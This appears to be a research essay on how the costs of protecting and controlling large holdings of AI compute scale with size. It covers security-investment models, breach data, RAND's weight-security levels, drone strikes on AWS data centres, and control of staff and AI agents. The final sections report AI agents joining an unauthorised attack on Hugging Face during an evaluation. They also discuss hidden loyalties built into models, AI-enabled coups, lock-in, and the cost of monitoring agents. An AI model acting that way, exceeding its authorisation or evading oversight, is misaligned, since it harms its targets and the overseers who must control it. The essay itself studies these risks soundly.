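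Some defence costs grow more slowly than the holding. If a security programme has a fixed cost of 100 and each unit protected adds 1, then protecting 100 units costs 2 per unit and protecting 900 costs 1.11. This effect fades as the holding grows and can never push the exponent b above 1. Fencing costs can also grow more slowly, because a square site with four times the area needs only twice the fence, an exponent of 0.5. A company that adds more sites of the same size doesn't get this saving.

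A large holder also sees more attacks and can use what it learns at one site to protect the rest. This private knowledge lowers b. Small firms can get some of the same benefit from companies that protect thousands of customers at once, and these services lower c for everyone who buys them. Automated monitoring also lowers b if one program can watch a million machines for little more than it costs to watch a thousand.

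For an AI system, how fast defence costs grow with the size of the holding would depend on the threat. Running more copies of itself would make the system harder to destroy but would give thieves more places to steal its weights from.

### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model of security spending, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, asks how much a firm should pay to protect a set of information. As *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) sets it out, an attack comes with probability p, succeeds with probability v and costs the firm ℓ, so the expected loss is vpℓ. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise

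[v − S(z, v)] × pℓ − z

A defender should stop spending on security when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. They consider two families of functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), for the probability S that an attack succeeds after the defender spends z. Here v is that probability with no added spending, and α and β describe how well security works. For both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected with no added spending.

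The cap is easiest to derive in the second family, where each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the expected loss is X with no spending, it falls to Xe^(−kz) after spending z, where k measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is ln(kX)/k. As a fraction of X, this is ln(kX)/(kX), which is at most 1/e. If X is $10 million and every $1 million halves the remaining risk, a firm should spend $2.8 million and accept an expected loss of $1.4 million. It should spend less if security worked much better, because it would need less of it, or much worse, because little of it would be worth buying.

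The model also helps in thinking about b. Suppose the firm grows until its expected loss is $100 million. If $1 million still halves the risk, because the same software protects everything, the best level of spending rises only 2.2-fold, to $6.1 million. If halving the risk now takes $10 million, because there are ten times as many machines to secure, it rises tenfold, to $28 million. As long as the cap holds, defence spending cannot outgrow expected losses for long, so b can stay above 1 only if expected losses rise faster than the holding.

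The cap assumes that a firm cares only about the average outcome and counts only its own losses, which may not be true of a large holder of AI. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a later extension in which losses that fall on other people raise the socially best level of spending by up to 37% of those losses. That increase could be large for a developer whose stolen model might harm the public.

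The same review mentions that Willemson asked in 2006 whether any general upper limit exists. The 37% cap can fail when partial measures achieve nothing. If only a complete package costing $9 million removes a $10 million expected loss, the firm should spend 90% of the expected loss. This breaks the assumption of diminishing returns, but some real security works this way, because locking nine doors out of ten may not stop anyone.

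Gordon and Loeb also leave out the attacker's choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a defender's best choice may be to spend as much as the full potential loss. The 37% rule is therefore a poor guide for defenders whose attackers spend more as the potential gain grows.

### When both sides spend more

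Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker has the resources to find A of them and the defender D, and each side finds a random selection, the expected number of zero-days is

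A × (N − D) / N

for A and D up to N. With 100 flaws and equal efforts, the attacker gets 9 zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, 25 when each finds 50, 9 again when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. Extra effort on both sides first helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who runs out of flaws left to miss.

The later stage may come very late, because one zero-day can be enough for a break-in. If both sides make equal efforts, the expected number of zero-days falls below one only when each side can find about 99 of the 100 flaws.

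They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where an attacker masses its forces at a gap until the defender has enough troops to fill the whole front. The pattern generally appears when (1) fully covering a weak point stops attacks there, (2) the defender can eventually cover every point, (3) the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and (4) the attacker needs to succeed at only one point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet condition 2. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, and defenders fire one at each missile, about 5 of 10 missiles get through, and about 50 of 100.

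The zero-day model implies that the cost of defence could level off for a holder of compute. If a system has 100 flaws, the defender must find 50 of them to keep the expected number of zero-days at one when the attacker can find 2. The defender must find 90 if the attacker can find 10, and 99 if the attacker can find all 100. The tenfold increase in the attacker's capability from 10 flaws to 100 therefore requires the defender to find only 10% more.

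This holds only if N stays fixed as the holder grows. A company that runs the same software on ten times as many chips can spend a larger budget searching the same code. If it grows by adding products and suppliers, it also adds flaws. When N, A and D all double, the number of zero-days doubles too.

States' defence costs might rise before they fall. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, arms burdens are low when defence has a strong advantage, because few arms are needed to deter an attack. States fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any war is large. If a state's growing holding moved it from the first situation to the second, its defence costs would rise sharply.

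### What breach records show

Expected losses equal the frequency of successful attacks multiplied by the average loss from each, so the growth exponents add. If the frequency grows as size to the power 0.6 and the average loss as size to the power 0.5, expected losses grow as size to the power 1.1.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 4,950 companies listed on US stock exchanges, 400 of which had a total of 735 data breaches between 2006 and 2015. Fewer than one company in ten had suffered a breach, but nine of the ten largest by market value had, and the bank HSBC had suffered 17. Breach frequency grew roughly as market value to the power 0.6. The largest breaches, measured by personal records taken, grew as market value to the power 0.66 until companies reached about $10 billion, then stopped growing.

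The three researchers offer two explanations. A company's exposure to attack may grow like the surface of a solid object, which increases more slowly than its volume. Or attackers may break into divisions with separate computer systems, as when Sony lost data from its PlayStation network in 2011 and from its film studio in 2014. Earlier research found that the size of a firm's largest division grows as the firm's size to the power of about two thirds, which is close to both of the three researchers' exponents.

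The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a database of more than 150,000 security incidents and groups firms by annual revenue. Its measure of incidents relative to the number of firms was 2.1 for firms with revenue of $10–100 million and 77 for those with $10–100 billion. That is a 37-fold increase for a thousandfold increase in revenue, which implies that the measure rises roughly as revenue to the power of 0.5. The typical incident cost $467,000 at firms with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion and $2.2 million at firms above $10 billion. The costliest 5% of incidents cost at least $12.3 million in the first group and $266 million in the second.

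The table lists the exponents. Those for Cyentia are approximate, and are calculated from its revenue groups by assuming that neighbouring groups differ tenfold in typical size.

| What grows with company size | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of breaches | 0.6 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Records taken in the largest breaches | 0.66 up to $10 billion, then about 0 | Wheatley and colleagues |
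| Incidents per firm, 2009 | 0.84 | Cyentia Institute |
| Incidents per firm, 2024 | 0.52 | Cyentia Institute |
| Cost of a typical incident | 0.34 | Cyentia Institute |
| Cost of an extreme incident | 0.67 | Cyentia Institute |

Every exponent is below 1, but some of their sums are above 1. The number of records lost each year would grow as size to the power 1.26 for companies up to $10 billion and 0.6 for larger ones. With Cyentia's 2024 figures, the exponent for yearly losses is 0.86 based on typical incidents and 1.19 based on extreme ones. Extreme incidents dominate the average loss, which was $14 million per incident over the past decade, compared with a median of $603,000. Expected losses therefore seem to rise about as fast as company size, perhaps slightly faster. Even with an exponent of 1.2, the limit in the earlier example would be more than a million units.

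Severe losses also appear to rise steeply with firm size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) finds that 0.7% of claims from firms with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger firms. However, large firms may not claim for small incidents, which would exaggerate the difference.

The exponents could be too low for the largest companies. Cyentia's measure rises from 77 for firms with revenue of $10–100 billion to 620 for those above $100 billion, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. If firms in the top group are typically eight times as large as those in the group below, the exponent between the two groups is about 1. But few firms are that large, and they may report more of their incidents.

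Large firms have become safer relative to small ones, though. Since 2008 the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenue below $100 million. For those above $100 billion it has fallen by a third or by half (the study gives both figures). Cyentia suggests that criminals may have moved to easier targets or that large security budgets may be preventing incidents, but it has no data on the cause. Larger firms can also absorb losses better. The $266 million threshold for an extreme incident is less than 3% of annual revenue for any firm above $10 billion, while the equivalent threshold of $9.1 million is more than 9% for any firm below $100 million.

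All these figures measure the risk that remains after firms have paid for security. A low exponent might mean that large firms are cheap to protect, or that they spend heavily to limit breaches. Spending data can help distinguish these explanations.

### What companies spend on security

IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), a survey of 587 heads of corporate security, puts the average security budget at 0.69% of revenue, up from 0.50% in 2020. If a company earned 20% of its revenue before paying for security, this budget would take about 3.5% of its earnings. With b = 1.5, a company reaches its most profitable size when defence takes two thirds of its earnings, and this one would have to grow some 370-fold to get there. The average company is therefore far from any limit set by the cost of computer security. The budgets exclude lawyers, lobbyists and most physical protection.

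In the same survey, 47% of respondents said revenue had grown faster than their security budget, and 21% said the reverse. That is consistent with an exponent below 1, but it could also mean that companies are falling behind on security. Only 22% of respondents with security teams of 100 or more considered them adequately staffed, although just 6% of those with teams of fewer than 10 did.

Security spending seems to rise almost in proportion to the size of a company's computer systems. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* reports that security takes 6.3% of IT running costs at small organisations, 7.1% at midsize ones, 7.0% at large ones and 6.9% at very large ones. The share is nearly the same in all but the smallest group, which implies that security spending scales with IT running costs with an exponent close to 1.

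Canadian data show how unstable such estimates are. Statistics Canada found that small businesses spent an average of C$19,000 on preventing and detecting cyber incidents in 2021, medium ones C$83,000 and large ones just over C$1 million. Small businesses have 10 to 49 employees and medium ones 50 to 249, according to Adriano's *Revealed*. If a medium business is typically five times as large as a small one, the exponent relating spending to size between the two groups was 0.9 in 2021. The survey's 2019 averages give 1.2, and those in *Cyber security and cybercrime challenges of Canadian businesses, 2017* give 0.6. These differences probably reflect who answered and what they counted as security more than any change in the cost of defence.

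### How far the figures apply to AI

Most of the companies in these studies were protecting customer records and ordinary business systems, often against criminals who wanted money. An AI developer's most valuable asset may be a single set of model weights. Sony's separate divisions limited what attackers could take in one break-in, but a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model.

That could raise the exponent well above 1. If successful break-ins grow as size to the power 0.5 or 0.6, and the value of the best model rises in proportion to the holding, expected losses from theft would grow as size to the power 1.5 or 1.6. With exponents in this range, the worked example reaches a limit at a few hundred units or fewer. These exponents are upper estimates, because a developer whose model is stolen loses only its exclusive use of the model.

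Chips differ from models because a raid or a fire can destroy only the chips on one site. If a company grows by adding data centres of the same size, the worst loss from a single attack stays constant. Expected losses would then grow only as fast as the number of successful attacks, and b could be as low as 0.5. As a company grows, its models might therefore become harder to protect relative to its size, while its chips become easier to protect.

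Studies of breaches at ordinary firms cannot show how often a well-funded state would succeed in attacking either kind of asset. They are even less applicable when the holder is a state, because its defence costs include armed forces.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

In the zero-day model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides. They should help attackers at first, then defenders once the tools can find most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which would favour defenders from the start. If both sides ran identical tools equally hard and the tools always found the same flaws, the attacker would gain nothing. Defenders must also find flaws faster than new code introduces them.

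Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that attackers use AI widely, but don't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. Baker Donelson's *Ten Key Insights from IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) says one in six organisations had breaches involving AI-driven attacks, most often fraudulent messages or faked voices and video. Some of these attacks might have succeeded without AI. Over the same period, the average cost of a breach fell worldwide to $4.44 million, the first fall in five years, but reached a record $10.22 million in the United States, where fines and detection costs rose.

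Defenders are paying more. BCG (2026) surveyed 302 heads of security in March 2026 and reports that spending keeps exceeding their own projections, which it attributes to AI and new compliance rules. So c has probably risen for many firms, but higher budgets are weak evidence about b, which depends on whether large firms' costs rose faster than small firms' costs.

Concentration depends most on whether the largest holder gets better defensive AI than everyone else. If each unit of defence becomes more effective in proportion to K^a, the cost of defending the holding becomes cK^(b−a). With b = 1.5 and a = 0.3, the exponent drops to 1.2 and the most profitable size rises from 178 units to 1.3 million. If a is above 0.5, defence costs no longer limit the holding's size. But if attackers can rent or steal a model as good as the holder's, they improve just as fast, and the exponent returns to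 1.5.

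## What it costs to protect data centres and model weights

To keep its model better than its attackers' models, a developer has to guard several things, some easier to steal than others. The weights fill terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them, and transferring a copy out of the building takes time. The research ideas behind a model may fit into a few lines of code or an engineer's head. Chips and buildings are hard to steal but easy to find, and a drone or a power failure can disable them.

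### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale that later work builds on. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each class. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to an armed break-in.

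| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Standard cloud services, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme |
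| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, checks on all devices with access |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, only extremely reliable suppliers |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is one in 100 at SL3, one in 10,000 at SL4 and one in 100 million at SL5. Real layers often share staff or suppliers, so an attacker who compromises one layer may get through several.

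The output limits at SL4 rely on the weights being large. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours through a connection that carries one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second, the same theft would take 93 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But one megabit a second is only about 20,000 words of text a second, so a developer whose customers need more than that has to set a higher limit, which also makes theft faster. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others considered them both ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate use.

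The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Beyond that, some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most over measures that slow down research, such as cutting access to the weights to a few tens of people.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that developers could build now from proven technology, if it only runs models they have already trained. Some of its links would carry data in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical parts work as designed. Connections, software changes and physical access would be so restricted that RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general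 use.

Training and research are harder to isolate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It requires every system that can reach the protected models to be on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in enclaves within that network, each in a single facility. Staff can't write and test code interactively inside an enclave, and nobody may work alone in the protected area. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new security features in chips.

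*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extends the scale from weights to know-how, which is far harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. At the top two levels, a developer might need isolated sites, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work and travel.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks for its July workshop on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from the US government's AI standards centre. It has also published draft guidance on AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations.

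### Where the developers stand

Developers disclose little about their own security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. She said this was her own assessment and that no laboratory states its level publicly. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but that doesn't show what either company has built.

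As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. RAND counts one or two leaks of leading models, from Meta and the French developer Mistral, but the copies came from outsiders to whom the developers had given access. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

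None of these commitments includes a budget. The average company in the IANS survey spends 0.69% of its revenue on security. At that rate, a developer would need revenue of about $48 billion a year to match an attacker who spread $1 billion over three years. States also reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than it would if they started from scratch.

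### What the top levels would cost

No sound public estimate of the cost of SL4 or SL5 seems to exist. RAND says only that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next. A rough calculation can still show which burdens would matter most.

PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts average construction costs at $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data centre would cost just over $1 billion to build, before chips, servers and networking. McKinsey expects land, materials and site work to take about 15% of investment in AI data centres and power another 25%, leaving about 60% for computing hardware. The construction figure may include some of the electrical work, so the whole site could cost from $2.7 billion (if construction is 40% of the total) to $7.1 billion (if it is 15%). The table uses $5 billion.

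| Burden | Assumed size | Cost | Share of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened buildings | Construction costs 50% more | $0.54 billion | 11% |
| Late opening | One year | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| Lost computing | 10% of capacity | $0.5 billion | 10% |

Two of the three assumptions are guesses. The third, the cost of delay, comes from a published model. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt US site more than $500 million over its life.

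Walls, shielding and guards add relatively little to the cost of a data centre, because most of the money goes on chips. McKinsey's cost breakdown implies that if security doubled the cost of land, materials and site work, the whole site would cost 15% more. Adding protection to a finished building could cost more, since *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, reports that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper.

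Computing time lost to security measures could cost more than the buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems, and that containing an attack means giving up expensive computing time. The SL5 draft would require large transfers out of an enclave to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

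Slower research may be the biggest drawback of security for a developer. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments of US intelligence programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and security slows its research by 20%. If the rival works at the developer's original pace, it catches up after 30 months. The developer might still accept this, because without the security a thief could wipe out the lead in a day.

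A developer may also be unable to keep serving its models to the public at SL5, the top security level; Thiergart leaves the question open. The developer could use its best model only for internal research and sell a weaker one, but it would then give up some of the revenue that pays for new compute.

### How high the cost must be to slow a leader

In 2025 OpenAI added three units of compute for each one it already had, while the world as a whole added two. If security had raised the price of new compute by 50% for OpenAI alone, the same budget would have bought only two units, and its share would have stopped rising. In general, the extra cost that stops a leader's share from rising is

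a/w − 1

where a is the number of units the leader would otherwise add for each one it has, and w is the same number for the world. When the world's stock triples, a leader whose compute would grow 3.5-fold stops gaining at an extra cost of 25%. One that would grow 3.2-fold stops at 10%.

The burdens in the table add up to about 31%, enough to stop a leader that would otherwise grow 3.5-fold but not one that would quadruple. This assumes its rivals pay nothing extra. Companies just behind the leader also have models worth stealing, so they would probably need similar protection, and then the cost wouldn't change anyone's share.

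Delay matters more than its price suggests, because the rest of the world builds so fast. Suppose a leader with 25% of the world's compute adds nothing for three months while everyone else's stock keeps tripling each year. Its share would fall to about 20%, or to 10% if the delay lasted a full year. Once the new sites open, the leader can resume its old rate of growth, and its share would keep falling only if there were further delays.

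### One large site or many

A developer that trains in one place has one perimeter to guard and needs no long-distance links between secure sites. But satellites can easily find a site that large, and one attack could stop all of the developer's training. Spreading the compute across several sites limits the damage from an attack, but it requires more guards and more links, and it creates more copies of the weights that could be stolen.

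Suppose a holding is worth V, successful strikes come k times a year on average and each strike destroys one of N equal sites. The expected loss is kV/N a year. If each site costs an extra g a year to guard and connect, the total is

Ng + kV/N

which is lowest at N = √(kV/g), where it comes to 2√(kVg). With a holding of $50 billion, one strike every ten years and $50 million a year for each site, the best number of sites is ten. Guarding costs $500 million a year and the expected loss is another $500 million, together 2% of the holding.

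If the holding quadruples and strikes stay equally rare, the best number rises to 20 and the total falls to 1% of the holding. If strikes also become four times as frequent, the best number is 40 and the total stays at 2%. Physical attack therefore takes a growing fraction of a holding only if strikes increase faster than the holding does, which might happen if a very large owner makes enemies faster than it builds data centres.

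The calculation assumes that a single incident destroys only one site. That is reasonable for fires, power failures and small groups of saboteurs, but much less so in a war, where an enemy can hit every site within range on the same day.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS data centre damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

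AWS confirmed structural damage and power cuts from the drone strikes, and water damage from firefighting. It divides each cloud region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so the region can survive the loss of one. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. Storage, databases and other basic services failed, and a ride-hailing company, payment firms and several banks reported disruption. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that the link between the banks' problems and the AWS damage was unclear.

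AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. In mid-September it announced that it could not restart several of the sites, as Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports. Some customers' data cannot be recovered, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS had advised customers in March to restore their systems from copies in other regions, so customers who kept such copies could recover. Keeping copies at distant sites protected customers better than using more sites in one region.

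The attack has affected decisions about where to build. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that after six months Amazon had given no date for recovery, and that the UAE was considering underground data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that Iran warned other US technology companies they could be next. IAPS considers AI data centres especially vulnerable outside the West, but expects energy and permitting constraints to push many of them there. The safest sites may therefore not be the ones where a developer can get power soonest.

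The effect on insurance is less clear, because there is no good public evidence of what Gulf owners now pay. Ordinary commercial property policies exclude acts of war, so an owner must buy separate cover or bear the loss. If a site earns 20% of its value a year, an annual premium of 1% of that value takes a twentieth of its earnings. A premium of 10% takes half, which would rule out most sites near a conflict.

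Investment worldwide did not fall, and the four largest US spenders, including Amazon, raised their 2026 spending plans during the year. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the outages as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions, so the strikes may have a more lasting effect on the Gulf's share of new data centres than on Amazon's. The strikes are also only indirect evidence about AI, because the services that failed were general cloud services, and a developer that lost its main training site could not simply move to another region.

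### Who pays

A firm's security budget shows only part of what it costs to protect its holding, because states supply air defence, intelligence and most policing.

At the higher security levels, developers also need state help with security inside their own organisations. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can catch spies from the most capable states, and suggest classified contracts or new legal powers as remedies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that companies will depend on intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. The US think tank IFP recommends that the government develop guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

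Governments have reasons to want data centres and model weights protected. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage by stealing weights. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that in July 2025 the US government declared building data centres a national security imperative.

State help with protection costs can greatly weaken the argument that a firm's growth limits itself. If those costs rise with the firm's size to the power of 1.5, its most profitable size quadruples when the state covers half of them, and becomes a hundred times as large when the state covers 90%. The state may want some control over the models in return, and a firm that refused would have to pay for more of its own protection.

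Firms can also avoid some of the cost by leaving out some protections. IAPS argues that firms are likely to underinvest in security because a breach also harms national security and other companies. A firm that underinvests can keep buying chips without slowing down, but it is more likely to lose exclusive control of its best model.

Working closely with a government can make a company's data centres a target, even if it lowers the cost of protecting them. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. Amazon's sites were exposed to retaliation for a war that others had started, and a company that builds abroad depends on the host country's air defences.

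A state that holds data centres and model weights pays the whole cost of protecting them. An AI system that held compute against its developers' wishes would have no claim on public protection, and would have to defend its machines against the police and armies that guard a firm's data centres for free.

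## Keeping control of staff and AI agents

Guards and fences keep outsiders away from a data centre, but its owner also depends on the people inside. Engineers can refuse an order, leak documents, take what they know to a competitor or demand a larger share of the profits. Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials, and governments have fallen because troops refused to fire on a crowd. The internal part of the enforcement cost is the pay, supervision and persuasion needed to keep these people cooperating.

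### Why control weakens with size

The economist Oliver Williamson modelled how control weakens as an organisation grows in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). A manager can supervise only so many people, so a larger organisation needs more layers of managers. Managers at each layer misunderstand some of their instructions or bend them to suit themselves, and information gets lost on the way back up. Williamson called this control loss, and it compounds from one layer to the next.

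Suppose each manager supervises ten people, and each layer achieves a fraction f of what the layer above intended. An organisation with N workers at the bottom has about log₁₀N layers of managers. If a perfectly directed worker produces output worth 1.5 times the standard wage, total output is worth 1.5N × f^(log₁₀N) standard wages. If everyone earns the standard wage, managers add about a ninth to the wage bill, bringing it to about 1.11N.

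| Intention preserved at each layer | Intention preserved with a million workers | Most profitable number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | about 250 |
| 95% | 74% | about 260,000 |
| 99% | 94% | no practical limit |

Halving the loss at each layer makes the best size a thousand times larger. A technology that made subordinates only slightly more reliable could therefore nearly remove the limit on size.

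Loss of control alone probably wouldn't stop a large AI company from growing, because some organisations are already very large. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at 130,000 at its peak and Amazon's at 1.5 million. Either these organisations lose very little control at each layer or their workers produce far more than they cost.

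Outright refusal, by contrast, depends on the order. Few employees would expose an employer for building another data centre, but more would do so for trying to seize power. Suppose each person needed for an illegal plan has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plan that needs ten people then has about a 90% chance of staying secret, while one that needs a thousand has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

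### How AI could remove the limit

80,000 Hours points out that AI workforces would let small groups carry out large projects without convincing a large staff that the work is acceptable. The groups with the best models would gain most, and they might keep those models to themselves. Inside each organisation, AI could replace employees until very few people directed all the work.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to the seizure of a state. It identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the capabilities a coup would need. A head of state might have military systems trained to obey him instead of the law. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into a model that helps train its successors, and the loyalty could pass through them to systems the army uses. In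 both cases, the plotters would no longer need a thousand people to keep the plot secret.

A coup in one country would still be far from world domination. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. A group that captured the richest state would still face the others, and would have taken over an existing concentration. But it could then tax and commandeer, which no firm can do.

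Past regimes have ended when a leader died, when successors wanted something else, or when subordinates rebelled. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by advanced AI could avoid all three. The institution could store its goals digitally without losing detail, compare its working systems with the stored version, and replace any that had drifted from it. With enough military and economic power to resist outside threats, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

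The argument is strongest on storage. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and at each check resets all five to the majority version. If errors are independent, three or more copies will be corrupted at the same check about once in 100,000 checks. More copies make this rarer. However, this method preserves only the text or the weights. It doesn't ensure that a system will apply old goals to a new situation as its founders would have wanted, and it would also preserve any flaw present at the start.

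The idea had less analysis to support it before that essay. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* describes lock-in as one of the weakest points in its series of essays about AI and the long-term future. It acknowledges that the series' treatment of lock-in was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel.

### What the argument assumes

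AI can remove the internal limit on a holder's growth only once it can do its staff's work. According to 80,000 Hours, surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but put full automation of occupations at 2116. In the meantime, the remaining staff may become more powerful. If AI does 99% of the work at a data centre and five technicians do the rest, those five can stop everything by walking out.

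The AI systems must also obey the right person. A developer could train its models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to powerful capabilities. If one model did the work of a thousand officials, each of whom could have refused, a reliable refusal trained into the model would replace the check they had provided. Whether AI weakens this check therefore depends partly on how developers choose to train their models.

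Monitoring also has to be cheap. Suppose a million agents each take a thousand actions a day, and an automated monitor passes one action in 10,000 to a human. If a reviewer can handle 100 alerts a day, the owner needs a thousand reviewers for the 100,000 daily alerts. Ten times as many agents would need ten thousand reviewers. The cost of human review therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the reviewers need managers of their own. To make monitoring much cheaper, the owner has to let AI systems settle most of the alerts, but then those systems must be obedient too.

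Finally, the systems must keep their goals as they learn and as the holder replaces them with newer models. Retraining the workforce every few months would create many opportunities for errors. In the lock-in argument, older, trusted systems check the new ones, which works only if the older systems can still understand what they are checking.

### What AI agents cost to control

Agents may be cheaper to supervise than people, but copies of a model share the same character, so they can all fail together, which a human workforce seldom does. If there is a 1% chance that the model would disobey a certain order, there is a 1% chance that every copy disobeys and a 99% chance that none does. An owner with an illegal plan would find this much safer than relying on a thousand employees, any of whom might talk. But an owner who needs the business to keep running would be exchanging frequent small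 losses for a small chance of losing everything at once.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The other 500 or so did not, so copies don't always act alike. But it would be extraordinary for more than half of a human workforce to join an unauthorised attack.

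Shared failures don't by themselves make a large holding harder to control. If there is a 1% chance each year that the owner's model fails in a way that destroys half the holding, the expected loss is 0.5% of the holding a year, whatever its size. The expected loss would grow faster than the holding only if larger groups of agents were more likely to go wrong, for instance because they had more opportunities to cooperate against instructions. Nobody seems to have measured whether larger groups do go wrong more often.

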